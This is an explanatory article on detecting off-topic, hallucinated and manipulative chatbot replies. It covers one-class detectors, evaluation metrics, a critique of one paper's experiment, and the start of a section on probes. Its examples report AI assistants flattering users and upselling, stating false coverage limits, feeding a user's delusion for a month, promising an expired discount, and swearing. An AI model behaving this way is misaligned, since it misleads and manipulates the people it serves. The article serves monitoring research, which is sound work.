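# Detecting off-topic or norm-violating behaviour in language model conversations

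## What the detectors look for and how they are scored

Conversation detectors are programs that read a dialogue between a person and a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) and flag messages from either side that should not be in it. Some detectors look for messages that leave the subject the assistant is there to handle. Others look for false statements, or for misconduct such as flattery and pressure. Developers either fit the program to ordinary conversations and have it flag whatever looks different, or train it on examples that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable.

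Health insurance is a typical setting. eHealth, a US insurance agency, turned to AI voice agents after struggling with high call volume (Vartabedian, *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*, 2026). A hypothetical text assistant in the same business works from a plan document that allows twenty physiotherapy sessions a year. It gives one member the correct limit and another a cocktail recipe they asked for. It tells a third, in the same assured tone, that physiotherapy is unlimited. It gives a fourth the correct limit, but also compliments their excellent judgement and nudges them towards the insurer's most expensive plan.

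The recipe, the false limit and the sales pitch are all faults, but a reviewer needs different information to recognise each one.

### A scope, a source and a rule

To judge the recipe, the reviewer needs to know the assistant's scope. Operators usually write it into a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, built 21 assistants this way, with prompts that set out each one's role, what it may do, what it must refuse and a stock reply for everything else. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, define an off-topic message as one that is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt. They write the detector as a function F(S, U) of the system prompt S and the user's message U, which equals 1 if U is off-topic and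 0 if not. The function needs both texts because the same request for a margarita gives 1 under an insurance prompt and 0 under a bartending one. If the prompt sets no limits ("Chat about anything" is their example), "off-topic" loses most of its meaning.

Such lapses are common enough to make the news. For example, The Information found that the website chatbot of Glean, an AI search company, would recommend two to three bottles of vodka for a holiday party of about twenty people.

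Detecting the false limit requires a check against facts, and researchers differ on which facts to use. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) sets out two criteria. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not support. Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue. A correct answer with no added detail passes under both criteria, while a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail added, fails under both. The criteria differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference omits. If the insurance assistant gives the twenty-session limit and correctly adds that the clinic on the high street opens on Saturdays, the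 reply is a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

A reply can be factually correct and still contradict its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that is supplied with a text dating Google's founding to 2001 but answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Even the factual-correctness criterion above would flag this answer, since contradicting the reference is enough. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts that some researchers would reserve the word "hallucination" for unfaithfulness to the evidence, because judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging faithfulness requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. For an insurer, the plan document is the authority, so faithfulness looks like the sensible criterion.

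Neither the scope nor the plan document exposes the sales pitch. Its figure is right and its subject is insurance. It breaks a rule of conduct, and somebody has to supply the rule. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, a JPMorgan project, check a model's output against behaviour guidelines particular to each application. For general-purpose chatbots the developer may write the rules: OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Researchers on manipulation have lists of their own. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, use five categories from *DarkBench* (2025), a benchmark of manipulative chatbot replies:

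- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery
- brand bias, which favours particular products
- anthropomorphization, where the model implies human feelings or memories
- sneaking, where it adds or alters content beyond what the user intended without making that plain
- harmful generation, meaning unsafe or misleading guidance

Operators sometimes recognise a rule only after their assistant has broken it. In February 2026 Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, started talking to customers about its mother. According to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), Woolworths attributed this to staff efforts to make Olive more personable, and removed that part of the script.

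The same reply can count as off-topic in one data set and as a norm breach in another. Lakara and colleagues treat a bank's ban on financial advice as a behaviour guideline, but it would fit just as well among the forbidden subjects in a system prompt like those Lei and colleagues write.

### What "out-of-context" hides

Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, uses "out-of-context" to cover responses with abrupt changes of topic, factual errors, logical inconsistencies or failures to keep to conversational norms. If normal turns fill a compact region in some numerical space, and faulty turns of every kind fall outside it, then one detector fitted to normal conversation will catch them all without anyone having to list the faults in advance. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, make a similar argument about unsafe content.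 New attacks and new kinds of harm keep appearing, and a detector built without unsafe data has no bias towards the kinds already known.

Pan's hypothesis covers hallucinations and norms, but the examples test only topics. Pan trained the detector on 20 passages about AI, set its threshold on 20 labelled items and tested it on 20 more, half of them in context and half out. One in-context item asks for the components of an LSTM cell, a building block of some neural networks, while its out-of-context counterpart asks for a classic margarita recipe. None of the examples Pan gives is a false statement about neural networks, or a rude or fawning one, so the good results show only that the method can distinguish machine learning from unrelated topics.

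Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, distinguish subtle deviations within a familiar category, such as a defect in an industrial product, from things that belong to no known category, such as a dog when the only known class is cat. A recipe in an insurance chat is like the dog. The false claim "Physiotherapy is unlimited" is more like the defect, and it is hard to detect because the same sentence would be true and ordinary under another insurer's plan. Sycophancy is also hard to spot. In an experiment with 150 participants, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people flagged only 4% of sycophantic turns. Software may not miss them as people do, but the result suggests that these turns look much like normal help.

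The grouping also muddles accounts of real failures. In the Air Canada case, the airline's chatbot promised a customer a discount that was no longer available. Lei and colleagues treat a model's willingness to answer out-of-scope questions as a warning sign for costly events like this one. But discounts are on topic for an airline chatbot, so a perfect scope check would have let the reply through.

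### Whose turn, and how many turns

A detector can read the user's messages, the model's replies or both, and the choice changes what counts as a fault. When a member asks the insurance assistant for a recipe and the assistant politely declines, the request is off-topic but the reply is what the operator wants. Chua and colleagues classify only the user's message. Lakara and colleagues specify an off-topic check on both the query and the output, but a behaviour check on the output alone. Hallucination is by definition a fault of the model. Norm breaches can come from either side, and sometimes from both. In 2024, the delivery firm DPD's chatbot swore at a customer because the customer had asked it to. Olive's family stories came unprompted, so a filter on user messages would have missed them.

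A detector can spot the recipe from a single turn, but it needs more of the conversation to spot other faults. Suppose the assistant wrongly assumes early on that a member has the family plan, then answers nine questions correctly for that plan. Each answer matches a genuine document, but the assistant misinterpreted an earlier exchange. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) identifies this pattern in failed multi-turn conversations.

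Norm breaches can build up in the same way. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words of transcripts in which ChatGPT fed a user's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands for nearly a month. One enthusiastic reply might pass as encouragement, but a month of them would not. Adler reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages in these transcripts, so single turns did carry some signal.

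Researchers have tried two ways of scoring long conversations. SpiralBench, a benchmark described in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), runs 20-turn conversations with a simulated user and has GPT-5 grade every reply on nine criteria, including sycophancy, escalation and pushback. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) feeds per-turn scores of reasoning quality to detectors designed for data streams. One of these is CUSUM, a method from 1954 that adds up small deviations until the total passes a limit. It can therefore raise an alarm about a gradual decline even if no single turn would trigger one.

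### From text to a score

Most detectors first convert text into numbers, which software can compare more easily than meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar texts similar lists. Questions about deductibles and copayments get similar embeddings, while a question about margaritas gets a less similar one. Anyone who has a text can compute its embedding.

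Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes one list per token. In some of the models that Chen and colleagues study, each list has about 4,096 entries. Hidden states may capture more about the text so far than its subject. But reading them requires access to the model's internals, which Pan had because the Llama and Qwen models in the experiment are open. A company that rents a closed model over the internet generally has only the text.

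Nearly every detector has the same form, whatever its input. It takes a turn, along with any context it uses, and outputs a score s. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the detector flags the turn if s > τ. Chua and colleagues' score is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how likely the message is to be off-topic. Chen and colleagues' score is a distance from typical safe inputs, with no fixed upper limit. The direction of the comparison is a convention, and Pan's detector instead flags a turn when the score falls below the threshold. A prompted judge is a general language model that is given a written rule and asked whether a turn breaks it. It may return only a yes or no, in which case the operator has no threshold to adjust.

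### Two learning problems

The two ways of building a detector differ in what the developer has to start with.

| | One-class detector | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data | normal conversations x₁, …, xₙ | conversations with labels (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where y = 1 means unacceptable |
| Task | find a score s(x) that is high for anything unlike the sample | find a score s(x) that is high where y = 1 |
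| Where the standard comes from | the sample | the labels |

The last row matters most for the three faults. A labeller can open the plan document, see that the limit is twenty, and mark "unlimited" as false. A supervised classifier learns from that label, though it may still need the document in its input to apply the lesson to a new plan. A one-class detector is never given a scope, a source or a rule. It only compares new conversations with past ones, and resemblance is a good proxy for staying in scope but much less obviously for truth or good conduct. It can also flag something harmless because it is new, such as the first customer to write in Spanish.

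Pan fits the detector to normal examples only but uses labelled examples of both normal and bad turns to choose the threshold, so even this one-class method needed some of the bad ones before it could flag anything.

### Ten scored turns

In this invented example, a detector has scored ten of the insurance assistant's replies, and a human reviewer has judged the same ten. The detector's threshold is 0.5.

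| Reply | Reviewer's verdict | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a cocktail recipe | bad (off-topic) | 0.95 | yes |
| Explains a deductible correctly, in Spanish | acceptable | 0.82 | yes |
| Advises on a divorce settlement | bad (off-topic) | 0.77 | yes |
| Flatters the member and steers them to the dearest plan | bad (norm breach) | 0.64 | yes |
| Lists the papers needed for a claim from abroad | acceptable | 0.51 | yes |
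| Politely declines to write a poem | acceptable | 0.40 | no |
| States that physiotherapy is unlimited | bad (hallucination) | 0.33 | no |
| Gives the correct physiotherapy limit | acceptable | 0.24 | no |
| Explains where to find a member number | acceptable | 0.15 | no |
| Gives the claims line's opening hours | acceptable | 0.08 | no |

The detector flags three bad replies (true positives, TP) and two acceptable ones (false positives, FP). It misses one bad reply (a false negative, FN) and correctly leaves four acceptable ones alone (true negatives, TN). Three rates follow:

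- **Recall**, the share of bad turns that the detector flags, is TP / (TP + FN) = 3/4, or 75%.
- The **false positive rate**, the share of acceptable turns that it flags, is FP / (FP + TN) = 2/6, or 33%.
- **Precision**, the share of flagged turns that are bad, is TP / (TP + FP) = 3/5, or 60%.

These metrics all depend on the threshold. At 0.9 the detector flags only the recipe, so precision is 100% but recall drops to 25%. At 0.3 it catches every bad reply but also flags half of the acceptable ones. Precision also falls as bad replies become rarer in the traffic.

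AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad turn scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Four bad and six acceptable replies make 24 pairs. The recipe scores higher than all six acceptable replies, the divorce advice and the sales pitch each score higher than five, and the false limit scores higher than three. The bad reply therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

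An operator who can tolerate few false alarms may get much less from the detector than they would expect from the 0.79, so Chen and colleagues also report recall at a false positive rate of 5%. With six acceptable replies, a single false alarm is already a false positive rate of 17%, so the 5% limit allows none. The threshold then has to rise to at least 0.82, where recall is 25%.

Accuracy, the share of all turns that a detector classifies correctly, is the least trustworthy measure. Lakara and colleagues tested off-topic detectors on 200 real queries, of which 154 were acceptable, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 77% accurate. A small language model without their training also reached 77%, one point above the same model with it. The trained model did better on their other measure, macro F1, which averages F1 over the acceptable and unacceptable classes. F1 is the harmonic mean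 of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R). The trained model's macro F1 was 0.66, while the untrained model's was 0.44, again the score for flagging nothing.

Pooling different faults into one score can mislead in much the same way. The detector in the table reached 75% recall by catching both off-topic replies and the one norm breach, but it missed the only hallucination. One example is too few to measure recall on a type of fault, but even a test set of thousands can produce the same misleadingly high average if most of its bad turns are easy to catch, such as off-topic recipes.

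## One-class detectors, trained on normal conversation only

One-class detectors learn from normal conversations alone, so they suit a developer with few bad examples, such as an insurer whose new chatbot has produced thousands of ordinary conversations and very few bad ones. The developer converts each normal turn into an embedding or a hidden state, which is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the detector draws a boundary around these points. Infinitely many boundaries could enclose the same points, so each method has to assume something about what normal data look like, and it will miss bad turns that fit the assumption.

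### The one-class support vector machine

*Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001) introduced the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Pan later applied to hidden states. The SVM is meant to find a region such that a new normal point falls outside it with probability at most ν, which the developer sets between 0 and 1 in advance.

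The method maps each point x to a point φ(x) in another space, usually one with many more dimensions. There it looks for a flat boundary, a hyperplane, with most of the mapped points on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. For n normal turns x₁, …, xₙ it solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

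Here w is the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, and ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ measures how far along that direction a mapped turn lies. The hyperplane's distance from the origin is ρ/‖w‖, so a small ‖w‖ and a large ρ push it towards the data. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which turn i falls short of the boundary. A small ν penalises slack heavily, so the boundary moves back towards the origin until it includes nearly every turn. A larger ν allows a tighter fit that leaves some turns outside.

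The solution gives a decision function:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

A turn counts as normal if f(x) ≥ 0. The kernel k(xᵢ, x) equals ⟨φ(xᵢ), φ(x)⟩, so the developer never has to compute φ itself. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), is a common choice. It is 1 for identical turns and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, f adds up the new turn's similarity to each stored turn, weighted by αᵢ, and subtracts ρ. A margarita recipe is unlike any of an insurer's stored turns, so its weighted sum is close to zero, below ρ, and the detector flags it.

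The weights sum to 1, and ν limits each one to at most 1/(νn). Every training turn outside the boundary takes the maximum weight, so at most νn turns can lie outside. With 1,000 turns and ν = 0.05, the maximum weight is 1/50 and at most 50 turns can lie outside. At least 50 turns must also have weights above zero for the total to reach 1. The turns with weights above zero are the support vectors, the only turns the detector has to keep.

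ν is an upper limit on the false alarm rate in the training data. With a large n, the limit also holds approximately for new normal turns. It does not guarantee any level of recall. A detector with ν = 0.05 might catch every recipe and miss every false physiotherapy limit. A developer who suspects that 2% of the stored conversations are bad can set ν to leave out about that many, but the method excludes the oddest turns, which may not be the bad ones.

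A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel requires only that normal turns cluster. The region it learns can be curved or split into separate parts, such as one for billing and one for claims. This flexibility requires a second setting, γ, which controls how tightly the boundary fits individual examples. Kernel methods also scale badly, because the computation they need grows at least with the square of the number of examples.

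### One cloud or several

A far older measure assumes that normal data form a single cloud, which may be stretched in some directions. Mahalanobis (1936), in *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics*, gave his name to a distance that takes the stretching into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The vector μ is the average of the normal turns, and the covariance matrix Σ measures how much they vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Suppose the normal turns are centred at (0, 0), with variance 4 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second and no correlation. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(9/4) = 1.5 and √(9/1) = 3. Normal turns often lie 3 units from the centre along the first axis but rarely along the second, so a threshold of 2 flags only (0, 3). Many papers leave out the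 square root, which gives 2.25 and 9 and doesn't change the ranking.

The contours of equal distance are ellipses, which is the right shape if the data follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in many dimensions). *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (2023) assumes that each class of text follows its own Gaussian and scores a new text by its distance to the closest class.

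Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tried the same approach on messages to dialogue systems. One of their data sets, CLINC150, has 150 intents (things a user might want, such as a weather forecast) plus out-of-domain requests that fit none of them. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text encoder, to recognise the intents, then measured each message's distance to the nearest intent. The AUROC was 0.984. At the threshold that caught 95% of the out-of-domain messages, the detector also flagged 6.8% of the in-domain ones. The method needed no out-of-domain messages for fitting, but it did need 15,000 normal messages labelled by intent, which is more labelling than most operators have done on their logs.

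The detector measures only how close a request is to permitted requests, so it can wrongly accept one that the system can't fulfil. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message", which is close to CLINC150's intent for sending a text message.

Without intent labels, the developer can use one average for all normal turns, but the assumption that those turns form a single cloud may then fail badly. If billing questions cluster around −5 on some axis and claims questions around +5, the average is 0, where no normal turn lies. A strange message at 0 would get the best possible score. *Rainproof* (2022) calls this problem the main drawback of Mahalanobis distance for models that generate text, and shows translation-model features that form several clusters.

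A Gaussian mixture allows for the clumps. It models the density of normal turns as a weighted sum of m clouds, each with its own centre and shape:

p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ), where the weights πⱼ sum to 1

The score is s(x) = −log p(x), which is high wherever normal turns are rare. In the billing and claims example, a two-cloud mixture gives the empty region between the clouds a high score. But the developer has to choose m and needs enough data to estimate every cloud. Each hidden state of Llama 3.2 3B, one of Pan's two models, has 3,072 entries, so an unrestricted covariance matrix for one cloud contains about 4.7 million distinct numbers.

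Even a single cloud is hard to fit to 20 examples. They can vary around their average in at most 19 independent directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and D(x) cannot be computed. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this happens often and that the usual repair is a pseudo-inverse, which works in the directions where the data vary and ignores the rest. With 3,072 dimensions, it would ignore more than 3,000 directions. If a recipe differs from machine-learning questions mainly in those directions, the difference will barely affect its score. Adding a small constant to every variance avoids this, but the score then depends mostly on the constant, which the developer made up.

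### Distance to the nearest examples

A nearest-neighbour detector needs neither a centre nor a covariance matrix. It stores the normal turns and scores a new one by its distance to the k-th closest:

s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, credit this score to Ramaswamy and colleagues (2000). With k = 1, a single recipe that slipped into the stored conversations would make every later recipe look normal, while with k = 10 it would take ten recipes to do so.

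The normal region can have any shape, but the method assumes that normal turns are about equally crowded everywhere. This is probably untrue of insurance chats, where thousands of people ask for the opening hours in nearly the same words, while claims from abroad are few and all different. If neighbouring messages are 0.1 apart in the first group and 1 apart in the second, a peculiar message 0.5 from the opening-hours group scores lower than an ordinary foreign claim, so no single threshold can flag the peculiar message and pass the claim. The local outlier factor, also from 2000, corrects for this by dividing the typical density around a turn's neighbours by the density around the turn itself. A ratio near 1 means the turn is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger ratio means it is isolated.

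### Deep SVDD

All of these methods take the numbers as given. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, train a neural network to produce numbers that suit the task. Their starting point is support vector data description (SVDD), which finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the normal data, and which is equivalent to the one-class SVM when both use a Gaussian kernel. Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a network φ(x; W) that has adjustable weights W, and trains it to pull every normal example towards a fixed centre c:

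minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The second term keeps the weights of each layer l small. After training, the score is s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². Another version of the objective includes the sphere's radius and a parameter ν that works as it does in the one-class SVM. Unlike the kernel and nearest-neighbour methods, neither version has to store normal examples.

A network can reduce the first term of this objective to zero by mapping every input to c, but then a recipe gets the same score as an insurance question. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that it is an optimal solution if training can move c, or if the network has bias terms (constants added at each layer), which let it produce the same output for every input. They therefore fix c near the network's initial outputs and remove the biases.

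Deep SVDD assumes that normal turns share features that bad turns lack. Ruff and colleagues tested it on images of digits, everyday objects and stop signs, where this assumption is plausible. It is less plausible for the false physiotherapy limit, because a network trained to compress correct answers about plan limits learns common features such as vocabulary, sentence pattern and polite tone, and the false answer has them too.

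### Perplexity

A developer can also skip the geometry and ask how well a language model predicts the text. For a turn of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A one-class detector uses a language model trained on normal conversation and flags turns with high perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the tokens in a turn. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The assumption is that bad turns are harder to predict than normal ones.

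A message's raw predictability depends on more than its topic, since common words in a common order are easy to predict whatever the topic. Podolskiy and colleagues tested a correction that uses two language models. The first is trained on normal messages, and the second on the same messages with half the words randomly corrupted, so that it learns general word statistics but little meaning. The score is −log(L(x)/L_bg(x)), where L(x) and L_bg(x) are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to the message. Its AUROC was 0.977 on ROSTD, whose out-of-domain messages are mostly vague or emotional, 0.914 on CLINC150, and 0.835 on SNIPS, which has only seven intents. Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa did better on all three, at 0.998, 0.984 and 0.976. However, RoBERTa had already been trained on a vast amount of general text and the two small language models had not, so the comparison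 is weak evidence about how perplexity under a current model would perform.

*Using Locally Learnt Word Representations for better Textual Anomaly Detection* (Breidenstein and Labeau, 2024) cites a 2021 finding by Arora and colleagues that language models are good at detecting a shift in domain, while methods based on a classifier's confidence are better at detecting a shift in content. This suggests that perplexity may miss a false statement in the assistant's usual style, which is an extreme case of a shift in content.

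Perplexity averages over tokens, which makes a single false word even harder to detect. If the assistant's answer has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Replacing one token with a false one that has a probability of 0.01 raises the perplexity only to 2.4, and an unusual surname could cause the same rise. The word "unlimited" may not even be improbable if other plans in the training data offer unlimited sessions.

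### Which numbers to feed the detector

Breidenstein and Labeau show how much a one-class detector's performance depends on the word vectors used to represent the text. They treated one category of AG News, a collection of news articles, as normal and the others as anomalies, and repeated this for each category. Each article's embedding was the average of its word vectors. With word vectors learnt from the normal category alone, a one-class SVM with a polynomial kernel had an AUROC of 0.873. With the same vectors and a Gaussian kernel, the AUROC was 0.208, far worse than guessing, because the detector usually scored normal articles as more anomalous than the anomalies. With vectors learnt from the whole collection, the Gaussian kernel reached 0.726 and a linear kernel reached 0.898, which was slightly higher than the scores of two more elaborate neural detectors.

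This weakens the claim that one-class methods need no bad examples. A developer can fit the SVM without them, but needs them to tell a kernel that scores 0.87 from one that scores 0.21. With only normal data, the developer could set both kernels to leave 5% of the training articles outside and would not know which one worked. Even the best result used vectors learnt from all the categories, including the anomalies, though without labels. Breidenstein and Labeau concede that such vectors will usually be unavailable in practice.

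The encoder matters as much for the other methods. Using Mahalanobis distance on SNIPS, Podolskiy and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.871 with features from a small convolutional network and 0.976 with features from RoBERTa.

Developers who use hidden states must also pick a layer, and the last one is not always the best. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed Mahalanobis scores at different depths of image classifiers and found that earlier layers often separated foreign images better than the final one. In a test with photos of everyday objects as the normal data and pictures of house numbers as the abnormal data, combining the scores from all layers raised recall at a 5% false positive rate from 55% to 91%. They set the weight of each layer by training a small classifier on validation images,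 so the simplest way to choose among layers was again supervised, but they report that the method kept its performance when they tuned it on normal images alone.

The designer must also choose which tokens' hidden states to use. A Llama-type language model processes text from left to right, so each token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that point. The last token is a natural choice because only its state can reflect the entire turn. But the model uses that state to predict what comes next, so it may contain more information about whether the sentence has ended than about what the sentence claimed. Averaging over all tokens gives a steadier measure of the topic but, as with perplexity, dilutes the effect of a single wrong word. Averaging therefore looks better suited to detecting recipes than false limits. A third option is to score every token separately and flag the turn if any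 score is high, but this makes false alarms more likely on long turns.

### Why distances blur in many dimensions

Most of these detectors depend on distances, which become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one. In their experiments, the effect appeared with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

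The condition is that the distances vary less and less relative to their average. One example is a set of points whose coordinates are independent and follow a standard bell curve. In 2 dimensions, two random points are on average 1.8 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some pairs are close and others distant. In 3,072 dimensions, the average is about 78 and the standard deviation only 1, so nearly every pair is between 75 and 81 apart. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* clarifies that the gap between near and far only has to grow more slowly than the distances themselves, as it does here, and need not shrink to zero.

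The effect is weaker for real text than for random points. Beyer and colleagues exempt data that fall into tight clusters, provided the new point belongs to one of them. Von Brünken and Zimek tie the effect to the data's intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of directions in which the data vary) rather than to the number of entries in each vector. If insurance questions differ from one another in only 30 or so independent ways, a hidden state with 3,072 entries behaves more like one with 30.

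Zimek and colleagues go further and deny that concentration is the main problem. An outlier that deviates in every dimension becomes easier to detect as dimensions increase, because each one adds evidence. Irrelevant dimensions make detection harder, because the outlier looks normal in them and they obscure the few dimensions in which it deviates.

Extending the earlier worked example shows this. If the data follow a bell curve in each of d independent directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal turn averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Suppose one turn is 3 standard deviations out in a single direction and ordinary in the others.

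| | 2 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance of normal turns | 2 | 3,072 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 78 |
| Squared distance of the odd turn | 10 | 3,080 |
| Standard deviations above average | 4 | 0.1 |

The turn stands out in 2 dimensions but not in 3,072. A recipe might instead have the usual variation in every direction, plus a shift of 1 standard deviation in 500 of them. Each shifted direction would then add an average of 2 to the squared distance instead of 1, for a total of about 3,572, which is more than 6 standard deviations above the average for normal turns. A change of topic alters most of the words and so plausibly causes shifts in many directions, while a false number in an otherwise ordinary sentence may cause shifts in only a few. If so, having more dimensions makes it easier for a one-class detector to catch off-topic turns but harder to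 catch hallucinations.

High dimensionality also makes the threshold harder to set. Zimek and colleagues warn that a detector can still rank outliers well in high dimensions even when its scores are no longer useful, because a tiny change in the threshold may flag everything or nothing. A detector could therefore have an excellent AUROC and still be unusable until somebody finds the right threshold, which is easiest with labelled examples.

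### Pan's experiment

Pan's January 2026 paper uses two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, and treats machine learning and AI safety as the normal topics. The 20 training examples include short prompts, such as a request to discuss the challenges of training very deep networks, and longer passages, such as one on why interpretability matters for safety. Pan ran these examples through each model and fitted a separate one-class SVM to the hidden states at each layer.

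To set the threshold, Pan scored the 20 labelled tuning examples, tried cut-offs across the range of scores and kept the one with the highest accuracy. The detector then classified the 20 test examples. Pan charts the results separately for each combination of model and topic, and reports that performance varied between layers but a number of them did very well. When projected onto two dimensions, the best layers' hidden states form clearly separate groups for in-context and out-of-context examples.

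The paper concludes that the method is "robust and effective" for detecting out-of-context turns, but it also describes itself as exploratory, which fits the evidence better.

The labelled tuning examples are a modest weakness. They were separate from the test examples, so they leaked no answers, and 20 labels take little effort to produce. But a one-class SVM has its own cut-off, f(x) = 0, which needs no labels, and Pan does not report how well that cut-off performed. There are reasons to expect that it did poorly. The guarantee behind ν applies to new data only when the sample is large, and this one had only 20 texts. Pan also gives neither ν nor the kernel. Pan's software library, scikit-learn, sets ν to 0.5 by default, and if Pan left it there, the boundary could have excluded as many as 10 of the 20 normal examples.

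The number of layers tested is more worrying. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and Qwen2.5 3B has 36, which makes 128 detectors over two topics, each tested on 20 examples. A detector that guessed at random would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so if all 128 guessed, two or three would be expected to reach 75% accuracy. Luck is a poor explanation for near-perfect scores, because a guessing detector would get 18 or more right only once in about 5,000 tries. The hidden states therefore very likely do carry information about the topic. But Pan identified the best layers by their results on the test set, so those results overstate how well the detectors would do on new conversations. Choosing the layer on the tuning set and testing only that one would have avoided the problem. Recall is also too coarse to rank the layers by, because with ten out-of-context test examples, a single miss lowers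 it by 10 percentage points.

The paper is also unclear about what the SVM received. It says in one place that it extracts the hidden states of all tokens and averages the decision scores, and in another that it uses the last token. The two designs could easily behave differently, and anyone trying to reproduce the result would have to guess which one was used.

Pan does not compare the one-class SVM with any other detector. The obvious baseline is a supervised classifier trained on the 20 tuning labels, which would have used the same information. A cruder one would count machine-learning terms such as "neural" and "LSTM". If that separates the test set just as well, the experiment gives no reason to examine the model's internals. In the introduction, Pan promises a detailed analysis of the detector's errors, which might have helped to settle this, but the paper contains none.

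The missing comparison matters more because the examples are easy. Pan says that the out-of-context items were "deliberately defined to challenge the detector", but the one given is the margarita recipe. The request to read a friend's text message, which fooled Podolskiy and colleagues' detector, is a much better challenge. For a machine-learning assistant, an equivalent might be a question about a chipmaker's share price or how the human brain stores memories. Pan's printed examples are also all stand-alone prompts or passages, so they do not show whether the boundary works in a dialogue, where a message such as "and the second one?" can be on topic.

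The paper suggests using sparse autoencoders in future work. These networks re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features, which could let a reviewer see what kind of novelty set off an alarm. They might also reduce the problem of irrelevant dimensions, if the features that matter are among the active ones.

The paper does not test for hallucinations. A suitable test would fit the SVM to correct explanations of machine learning and then score matched pairs of true and false statements, such as "an LSTM cell has gates" and "an LSTM cell has no gates". The statements in each pair would share a topic, a style and nearly all their words, so a detector that told them apart could not be relying on the topic.

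## Supervised classifiers and prompted judges

Supervised classifiers learn from labels, so they can learn distinctions that have little to do with how unusual a turn looks. The fastest designs add a few milliseconds to each reply, while the slowest run a second language model, which may take longer to check a reply than the chatbot took to write it. Prompted judges are among the slowest, but they follow a written rule and need no training labels.

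### Linear probes

A probe is a small supervised classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input. The simplest kind is logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of a hidden state x by a weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The output p is the estimated probability that the turn is unacceptable. Training searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss over n labelled turns, with y = 1 for unacceptable turns as before:

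L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

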